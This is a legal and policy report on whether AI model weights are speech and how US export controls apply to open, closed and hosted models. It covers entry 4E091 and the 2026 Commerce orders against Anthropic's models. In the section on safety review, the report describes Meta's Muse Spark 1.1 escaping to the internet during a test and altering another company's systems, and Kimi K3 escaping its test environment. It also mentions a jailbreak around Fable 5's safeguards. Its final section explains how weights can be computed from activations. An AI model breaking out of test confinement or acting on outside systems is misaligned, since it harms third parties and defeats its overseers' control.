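In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but it limited its decision to source code. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do. The panel answered that source code is protected even though machines can run it, because people also write it for other people to read. The panel also found that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion and lacked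 adequate procedural safeguards.

That opinion has no legal force today, although other courts still cite its reasoning. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and that the State Department settled before the rehearing.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains good law. In that case, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court then sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional, so it left no binding ruling against export licenses for software.

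The government can restrict code even when courts treat it as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs as speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did and affected expression only incidentally.

### Whether weights resemble source code

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not protected speech. Programmers can read each other's source code, but a model's weights are typically a list of billions of numbers, and even an expert cannot learn what they mean without running the model or using sophisticated computational analysis. In this respect, weights are closer to object code than to source code.

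He also borrows an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who had criticized *Junger*, that a new padlock isn't speech just because handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works. If every object that conveys information about itself counted as speech, the First Amendment would cover almost everything.

Weights do resemble source code in some ways, though. Researchers share weights so that others can check their results, and some study the numbers to learn how a model works. Rozenshtein answers the related argument that weights are scientific data by saying that people mainly use them to run a model. That is surely true of most downloads, but less obviously true of a small model that a safety laboratory releases to demonstrate a flaw. The laboratory would have a better claim to protection than a company releasing a commercial chatbot. Rozenshtein also allows that a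 release can be protected when distributing the weights expresses some other message, such as opposition to regulation.

He also concedes, perhaps more importantly, that a limit on sharing weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because it consists of object code. In 2024 he answered that most people used hosted models and did not need the weights. That answer is weaker now because open models are "surging in popularity" in the United States, as Vagle observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026).

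In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI outputs are protected because Americans have a right to receive information from any source. He adds that a developer's choices about training data and guardrails are editorial choices, which the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Someone challenging controls on published weights would have to extend the argument about outputs to the weights file that generates them. An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models have a claim to be pure speech. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. For releases with a message, Rozenshtein expects a test that is easier for the government to meet, requiring an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a restriction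 no broader than necessary.

Rozenshtein's comparison with object code seems stronger for large commercial models, so a carefully limited rule could well survive a court challenge, but neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* settles the question. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

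### Designing a license that could survive

Vagle also considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because a system with those protections would be much more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech.

A system for reviewing weights before release could follow the rules for film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, that a court must be able to rule promptly, and that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected. Under similar rules, BIS would face a deadline and have to go to court to block a release. Clear technical criteria would limit officials' discretion, and papers and human-readable code, which have the strongest claim to protection, could be exempt.

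BIS's ordinary licensing process was not designed to control published weights. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act that lets BIS write rules quickly also removes the usual route for challenging its decisions in court. Congress would probably have to create another way to challenge them.

Requiring a license for the first release of a model's weights would be easier to defend than a general amendment of section 734.7. If weights are speech, the license requirement would still be a prior restraint, but it would apply to a few developers and a single decision. The amendment could require anyone who wanted to share a copy with a foreign colleague to get permission.

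### Where controls could still work

Export controls can still reduce the risks of open models after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints", according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A chokepoint is a place where a few people or companies control something many users need.

Existing rules already cover some likely candidates for control, including American developers' unpublished weights and private training code, and US persons' work for Chinese military intelligence.

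Controls could also target companies that host models, because these companies can see who their customers are and refuse to serve them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but also says that firms providing access to models are often well placed to deal with misuse.

Gomes proposes chips that can prove what kind of work they are running, so that regulators could check how people use a model without restricting its weights. Such a system would take years to have much effect because older chips lack the feature. Buyers also evade hardware controls, and Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

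### Whether restriction would move the risk elsewhere

Gomes objects to restricting open weights mainly because people would still use AI, but where nobody could supervise them. He expects some to turn to unauthorized tools, others to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others to choose providers outside Western rules. The effect could be strongest in poorer countries. He cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had cloud regions with GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Many institutions elsewhere can run advanced AI on their own machines only by downloading a model that someone else has trained.

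His evidence for displacement is suggestive but indirect. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said their organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that people get around workplace bans, but it doesn't measure what they would do if the government restricted open weights. Chip smuggling is also a loose comparison, because a smuggler has to move hardware across a border.

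If the United States restricts American models, users may turn to foreign ones. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 openly the day after the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, according to Lawfare. The timing shows how quickly users could find an alternative, though it does not prove that the order caused the release. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world toward Chinese models.

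These arguments are strongest against a rule that leaves people with no lawful alternative. Gomes himself thinks fewer users would switch to unmonitored systems if the government paired a restriction with subsidized access to monitored cloud services, although people determined to avoid oversight would still switch.

### Reviewing open and closed models alike

MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models but wants them to face the same safety review as closed ones. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester's mistake let it onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the new model from the tests its predecessor faced. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not intrude on anyone else's systems.

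Critics object that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. A better reply is that accidents like Muse Spark's can happen to ordinary users who have left every safeguard in place. A review could catch such failures even if it did nothing to stop a determined attacker.

Özcan and colleagues reach a similar position from the developer's side. They propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only with credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a later article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, argues for better technical safeguards and common standards.

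A safety review would be separate from export controls and could apply to models used inside the United States. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) recommends the same mandatory testing for Chinese models on the American market as for American ones. But he accepts that a review needs the power to ban models that fail, so developers could still need something close to a license to release weights. That would raise the constitutional questions again. American law would also have little power over companies and servers abroad, and MacCarthy looks to cooperation with China to address this.

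## Giving closed weights to a foreign researcher

The exclusion for published material doesn't cover weights that a developer keeps private but shares with an outside researcher, so the researcher's location, nationality and employer matter.

Suppose a company in San Francisco wants three people to study its model: a professor in London, a Brazilian scholar visiting a Californian university, and a Chinese-born professor in California who holds a green card. Sending the weights to London is an export. Giving them to the Brazilian scholar is a deemed export to Brazil if weights count as technology or source code. The professor with the green card is not a foreign person, so giving him the weights is not an export.

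Whether the company needs a license for the first two depends on how the EAR classify the weights. From January 2025 to November 2026, the Commerce Control List had an entry, 4E091, for the weights of very large closed models. The government never enforced it. As of December 2026, no entry on the list is specific to model weights.

### Technology, source code or object code

The EAR divide software into source code and object code, and treat technology separately. If weights are object code, the company can give them to the Brazilian visitor in California without making a deemed export.

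Weights fit poorly in the category of source code. Source code sets out a process in a form that a programming tool can turn into something a machine runs. A weights file is a list of numbers that a separate program loads, and it doesn't set out a process. The program that loads it has source code, and a developer that hands over its private code along with the weights has to classify both.

There is a better argument for treating weights as object code. In the First Amendment debate, Rozenshtein compared the two because people cannot read either directly. BIS described AI models as "software programs" in its January 2025 rule, and someone could argue that the weights are part of the finished program. But no compiler produces weights, and the processor executes the program that multiplies other numbers by them, not the weights themselves.

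Weights fit the EAR's definition of technology in the sense that they are necessary for using a model, since its code can't produce useful answers without them. The fit is a little awkward because the definition suggests blueprints and manuals, and weights seem more like the product than instructions for using it. BIS nevertheless classified them as technology when it created 4E091. It also exempted some foreign employees from the license requirement for deemed exports of weights, which would have been unnecessary if it considered weights object code.

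Now that 4E091 is gone, it would be risky for a developer to assume that closed weights fall outside the EAR. The developer could argue that weights are neither software nor technology, and the EAR generally do not cover information that isn't technology. But BIS treated weights as technology in the only entry it has written for them. The developer can ask BIS to classify the file, but BIS warns in part 734 that nobody may rely on its classifications or advisory opinions as determinations that an item is subject to the EAR.

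The safer course is to treat closed weights as technology. This adds little burden for a developer at the moment, because most releases of unlisted technology don't need a license.

### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's abilities because performance tends to rise with computation when the architecture stays the same. It said it would consider better measures if they emerged. BIS did not set a lower threshold because weights below that level were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models.

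BIS gave exporters a way of counting operations, using a simple network layer as its example. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a piece of training data, and about four more when the training algorithm works backward to adjust the weights. A model with N parameters and D pieces of data therefore needs about 6ND operations. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, the words and word fragments it reads. With 2 trillion parameters and 25 trillion tokens, the total is:

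6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26

The formula overstates the total for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. Later training, such as fine-tuning, also counted toward the threshold, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

Another counting rule applied if more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate the data and, if the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train that model. Suppose a laboratory trained a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished text from a closed model that had taken 3 × 10^26. The small model's total would be at least 3.2 × 10^26, well over the threshold. The rule could therefore have covered safety researchers who train small models to imitate large ones,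 even though their own training runs used far fewer operations than the threshold.

An exporter needed a license to send weights covered by 4E091 to any country. If the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside a list of trusted places, BIS would presume that it should refuse the license. BIS argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to all of a model's capabilities, and that further copying would then be difficult to stop.

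The control also covered weights that developers produced abroad on advanced chips or computers subject to the EAR. A French company that trained a model in France on such hardware could therefore have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil. This extension applied only to items under 4E091, so it covers nothing without that entry.

### Trusted countries and foreign staff

BIS created a license exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for recipients in the 19 trusted places. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The others were the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS picked places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to put advanced models to good use.

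The exception depended on where the recipient had its headquarters. A British company could keep the weights in a third country, unless that country was Macau or under a US arms embargo. The London office of a Brazilian company could not use the exception. The recipient also had to store the weights in a facility that met specified security requirements. The London professor's university would have qualified if it had such a facility, which is a lot to ask of an ordinary computer science department. A university in São Paulo would have needed a license that BIS expected to refuse.

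The rule was less strict for foreign staff, requiring no license for a deemed export to a "permanent regular employee" of an organization with its headquarters in a trusted place. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at the San Francisco company could therefore have worked with the weights without a license, as could a Chinese researcher with a permanent job at a British laboratory that had lawfully received them. Without this provision, the leading developers would have had to seek licenses for many of their own engineers.

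The Brazilian visitor would not have benefited, because her permanent employer is in São Paulo, so the company would have needed a license to give her the file. A Chinese engineer would have had easier access than she would. That makes more sense if the concern is control over the person rather than nationality, because an employer can supervise its permanent staff, while a visitor will go home. Visitors are common in academic research, and a facility that relied on them would have had much more trouble with 4E091 than a company would.

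### Open models and weaker closed models

The entry did not cover published weights. When it wrote the rule, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now". It counted safety research by small, independent groups among those benefits.

A private fine-tuned version of an open model stayed outside 4E091 unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of a figure based on the best open model. BIS's introduction to the rule gave the fixed number as 2 × 10^25 instead, apparently an oversight. The private version was still subject to the EAR even when it fell outside 4E091.

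BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the most advanced open one, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

The text of the entry compared the models by training operations rather than directly by ability. An exporter had to estimate how many operations someone would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than that. So a closed model with an enormous training run could stay under control even if it performed badly.

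The benchmark figure was not supposed to fall when training methods improved, so that exporters would have some certainty. It could rise whenever someone released a stronger open model. Exporters could apply the test themselves, using any available guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a classification.

### How BIS withdrew the entry

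The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. They had until 15 January 2026 to meet the security requirements for storing weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that nobody outside the government knew when a replacement would come or what it would contain.

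The entry remained in the regulations. A developer that ignored it was relying on a statement about enforcement, which officials could in principle have reversed. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

In its first attempt to repeal the rule formally, BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule to rescind parts of the 2025 framework on 26 February 2026, but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

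The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, finally rescinded the 2025 framework. BIS confirmed in the rule that it had never enforced the framework. Most of the new rule concerns computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions removed, while a few provisions on chips survive. Copies of the EAR from before 19 November may still refer to 4E091.

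### Three models under the old and new rules

Comparing three models shows the effect of the repeal. Suppose that American companies trained all of them for general use, that no other entry on the Commerce Control List describes them, and that BIS has not sent any of the companies a special order. Model A is open and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Model B is closed and took 8 × 10^25. Model C is closed and took 3 × 10^26.

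| Model | January 2025 rule, as written | Rules of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A: open, 3 × 10^26 | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| B: closed, 8 × 10^25 | EAR99; no license for most transfers | EAR99; no license for most transfers |
| C: closed, 3 × 10^26 | Under 4E091 unless a strong enough open model existed; license needed worldwide, with an exception for trusted recipients | EAR99; no license for most transfers |

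Model A's size makes no difference under either set of rules, because its developer has published the weights.

Model B was below the threshold in 2025, so it fell into EAR99. Another 2 × 10^25 operations of training would have brought its total to 10^26 and placed the model under 4E091, unless the exemption for weaker closed models applied.

Model C is the only one whose treatment has changed, and its treatment under the 2025 rule depended on what other developers had released. In January 2025, no open model was known to exceed 10^26 operations, so C would have been controlled. Once Model A is available, and if it is the best open model, C's status depends on how many operations it would take to match A using published methods. If 3 × 10^26 or fewer would be enough, C is still controlled under 4E091, because its developer used at least that many. But A's developer might have used an unusually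 efficient method and kept it secret, so matching A could take more. If it would take 4 × 10^26, C is exempt.

C's developer would have struggled to know which of these was true. The exemption would also have weakened 4E091 over time. Lawfare's assessment of Kimi K3 indicates that open models have come much closer to the American frontier since January 2025. Each stronger release could have exempted more closed models. By late 2026, 4E091 might have covered only the newest ones, even if BIS had enforced it. The repeal therefore changed less than it first appears, although BIS most wanted to control the newest closed models.

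If the San Francisco company's model is C, then as of December 2026 the company can normally send the weights to London, give a copy to the Brazilian visitor in California, or send them to the visitor's university in São Paulo, all without a license. The Commerce Control List also would not by itself require a license to send them to an ordinary university in Shanghai. China is under a US arms embargo, but that embargo does not stop exports of most EAR99 items.

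### What still restricts closed weights

EAR99 covers items that no other entry describes, so a developer has to check the other entries before classifying its weights as EAR99. This check is most likely to matter for specialized models. Entry 4E001, for example, includes technology for developing "intrusion software", broadly software that defeats a computer's defenses. A model trained on controlled weapons data could also fall under the State Department's separate rules for military items. A general chatbot is unlikely to raise either problem.

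Exporting even EAR99 items to some destinations requires a license. Cuba and North Korea are the clearest cases, and exports to Iran are also subject to Treasury sanctions. The rules for sharing technology inside the United States with a national of one of these countries can differ from the rules for sending it there, so a developer should check that country's rules before giving weights to, say, an Iranian postdoctoral researcher in Boston.

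Whether a developer needs a license also depends on the recipient. Most organizations on the Entity List cannot receive any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 weights, without a license. In September 2025, BIS expanded these restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organizations, but it later suspended the expansion. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. If BIS lets the suspension end then, a developer will have to find out who owns a foreign laboratory as well as check the laboratory's name against the list.

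A developer also needs a license if it knows the recipient will use the weights for certain weapons programs or military intelligence work. These limits are broader than those on US persons who work with published models. Because closed weights are subject to the EAR, a foreign laboratory that received them lawfully can violate US law by passing them on for one of these uses.

These obligations can also apply to modified copies abroad. If the London professor fine-tunes the weights, the result still contains US-origin technology. The exemption for foreign technology with little controlled US content might help, but a laboratory must file a one-time report with BIS before relying on it. EAR99 weights would rarely count as controlled content for most destinations. But it isn't clear that a lightly fine-tuned American model counts as "foreign technology", so the laboratory would do better to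 treat it as still subject to the EAR.

BIS can restrict closed weights again without restoring 4E091. Under part 734, it can give an item a temporary classification, such as 0E521 for technology, while it decides whether the item needs a permanent entry. It can also impose a license requirement on a single company, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed. A developer that plans to share closed weights therefore has to check its correspondence with BIS as well as the published regulations.

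## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

A researcher in Toronto who prompts an American company's hosted model receives text but no weights. Since 2009, BIS has maintained that using software remotely does not export it. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use two of its hosted models. The department withdrew the order eighteen days later, and the lawsuit against it ended without a ruling.

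### The three cloud opinions

BIS set out its position in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering questions from particular companies. The first, dated 13 January 2009, answered a company's question about grid and cloud computing, in which customers run programs on a provider's machines. BIS said that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore doesn't have to ask about customers' nationality. It also isn't the exporter when a customer takes data out of the cloud. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that this makes the user responsible for compliance.

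The 2009 answer has limits. A provider still makes an export if it sends a foreign customer software subject to the EAR. Unpublished manuals, instructions or consulting that teach the customer to use the service count as technology and are also subject to the EAR. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) warned that cloud companies could trigger the rules this way without noticing. BIS also said that US persons still may not knowingly provide computing services to certain weapons programs, and that Treasury sanctions may require a separate license.

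The second opinion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (11 January 2011), concerned a provider's own staff. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a cloud provider doesn't need deemed export licenses for the foreign nationals who administer its systems. This fits the 2009 reasoning that the provider is not exporting its customers' data. The opinion is less helpful to an AI company whose foreign engineers handle the company's own weights.

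The third opinion covers the situation closest to a hosted model. A company had asked about online stores where customers run an application in the cloud instead of downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. This was true even when foreign governments used certain restricted encryption software. BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", but didn't say when.

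Prompting a model looks much like the 2014 case, with the prompt as the data and the answer as the processed data. One difference is that a model's answer can contain technical information that the user never supplied, such as working code for a cyberattack. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. Even so, companies widely rely on all three opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about the Anthropic order at the end of June 2026.

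### The orders to Anthropic

The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters usually concerned particular Chinese customers and often came before broader public restrictions, and the department doesn't publish them. It can also issue them quickly. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications need (S&P Global, 2026).

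Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June 2026 about Mythos 5, its most capable model, and Fable 5, a version of Mythos that it had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the main sentence, which required an individual license before any export, reexport or transfer of the models to any country, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, except permanent residents and those with protected status.

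Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't set out the evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

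David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the jailbreak as far more serious, saying it could make a cyber weapon operable. He also claimed that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off that night for everyone, including American customers, to whom the order didn't apply.

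Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed the order in a second letter. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick had considered the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the passage extending the exemption to those organizations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

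The wording of the exemption would matter to a university on such a list, because a visiting scholar or an unpaid student is not clearly an employee. Lutnick still described access as an export, though one that no longer needed a license, and did not concede that the first letter had gone too far.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to three conditions:

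- it would look for security risks and address them proactively;
- it would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- it would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick said the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

### Interim controls on emerging technology

The first legal ground in the June letter was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model with unusual hacking ability could plausibly qualify. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, so officials who fear a dangerous release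 can reasonably stop it first and settle the technical merits later.

The main objection is about procedure. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before identifying the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. His explanation was about is-informed letters in general, and it leaves open whether section 4817 imposes its own procedure.

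It is also unclear which technology was controlled. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick didn't say which item. This objection would be easy to answer if the order had covered only the weights, which BIS had already classified as technology in entry 4E091. But very few of the people who lost access had ever been able to obtain the weights.

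### The risk of military-intelligence use

Lutnick's second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which applies when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. That section covers any item subject to the EAR, so it didn't matter that the Commerce Control List had no enforced entry for weights. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern.

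The order's scope is a difficulty because section 744.22 names particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick required a license for every foreign person in the world. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls this odd and adds that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The government could reply that an order limited to China would be easy to evade, because customers can share their hosted access. An agency in Beijing could use an account that someone opened in Canada. This is a reasonable argument for covering customers in friendly countries. It is much less convincing for Anthropic's foreign engineers, whom the company can identify and supervise. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

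The House members also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and remained unrestricted. If Anthropic was right that they did, a Chinese agency could have used one of them. That would make it harder to defend the finding that these two models posed an unacceptable risk, though it would not by itself make the order unlawful.

Anthropic could also have argued that its models were outside the EAR because they were already available to the public, and the Harvard essay calls this a plausible defense. The argument seems weak for a closed model because section 734.7 requires that the public be able to pass on what it receives, and the millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not copy its weights.

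### Whether an answer releases technology

Both legal grounds require an export, reexport or transfer. For a user inside the United States, that means a release of technology or source code. The Harvard essay relies on BIS's 2016 explanation that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that merely potential access is not one. Someone who uses Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. On this view, the department had no authority to restrict foreign users living in the United States.

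According to the essay, the government is likely to respond that access to a hosted model allows distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. The essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers can work back from object code to source code with enough effort, yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed export rule. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make a model's answer a deemed export.

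This comparison works only for users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For a researcher in Toronto, the better argument is that Anthropic sends her only the model's answers. Distillation doesn't give her the original weights either, because it produces a different model that imitates the original.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government would do better to argue that some of a model's answers are themselves technology. If the EAR control a tool for cyberattacks, information necessary for developing or using that tool can be technology, and a model might produce such information on request. The user clearly receives the answer, so the government would have no difficulty showing a release. This argument also fits the 2014 opinion, in which BIS accepted that technology might be exported through the cloud.

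The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help with. It adds that answers nobody has requested yet are only potentially accessible. Both points seem right. A theory about dangerous answers could support an order to block certain requests, or to license access for people likely to make them, but it doesn't easily support banning a foreign student from asking for help with a poem. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to justify a blanket ban by showing that Anthropic's existing filters were inadequate, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

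The order was easier to justify where it applied to the weights, which Rozenshtein calls the "cleanest fit" for export controls. He also notes that a control limited to weights would not affect ordinary users and would mainly restrict foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government can regulate cloud services when it writes rules for them. Treasury's sanctions on Russia, for example, already cover certain cloud-based services, as the Harvard essay points out. But those sanctions rest on a different statute from export controls, one that protects the exchange of "informational materials", and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

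### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), its claims included a contractual right to use Fable 5 and an argument that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs were informational materials.

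One of Legion's lawyers said *Legion LegalTech v. United States* was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so it set no precedent. A future case could also end without a ruling, because the department can withdraw a letter before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

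Congress has considered settling the question by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would authorize BIS to control remote access by foreign persons to items under US export jurisdiction. According to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, this would include access over the internet. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the Banking Committee. The legislation was still pending at the end of June 2026.

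Opponents of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power, since Congress would have little reason to grant a power BIS already had. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both make this argument. It supports the opponents' position but isn't decisive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and a vote in one chamber doesn't change the law. The three advisory opinions are better evidence because BIS itself explained in them what its rules meant.

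If the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which items, users and countries to cover before any hosted access needed a license. The agency has already issued a rule on China's remote access to advanced chips. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) covers that rule, as does a later section of this report.

### Reading activations and fine-tuning from a distance

The three cloud opinions are about customers who send in data and get results back. Safety researchers often need to examine the inside of a model, which none of the opinions covers. Whether that kind of access counts as an export therefore depends on the definition of "release".

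If the researcher in Toronto sends a closed model 200 prompts and records the activations at one layer, she receives numbers that the model computed from her prompts. She can learn something about the model from them, such as how many values the layer produces, but she cannot use them to run it. Providing them looks closer to sharing processed data than to releasing the weights, although a developer could argue that unpublished details of the architecture are themselves technology.

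A large enough set of activations can reveal the weights themselves. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to produce another list, y. If a researcher sees both x and y for enough different inputs, she can work out W with ordinary algebra. In a tiny example with two weights, the input (1, 0) gives 2 and the input (0, 1) gives 3, so the weights must be 2 and 3. For a step that takes n numbers, n independent inputs are enough in principle:

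W = Y × X⁻¹

Here the columns of X are the n inputs and the columns of Y are the matching outputs. A step that takes 8,000 numbers would need 8,000 independent inputs. A few long documents contain that many tokens, and a language model computes a separate list of numbers for each one. In practice, rounding makes the answer less exact, and many inputs are too similar to be useful. The researcher also needs the values immediately before and after the multiplication, but a host may show her only the combined result of many steps.

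The legal position probably changes somewhere between the 200 prompts and a complete record of every layer. BIS's view of potential access suggests that a host does not release the weights merely because someone could calculate them. If the researcher does calculate them, she has technology that the host never published, and a host that gave her everything she needed would struggle to argue that it had released nothing. Hosts can avoid most of this problem by running her analysis on their own servers and returning only the results, or by limiting how many raw activations she can download.

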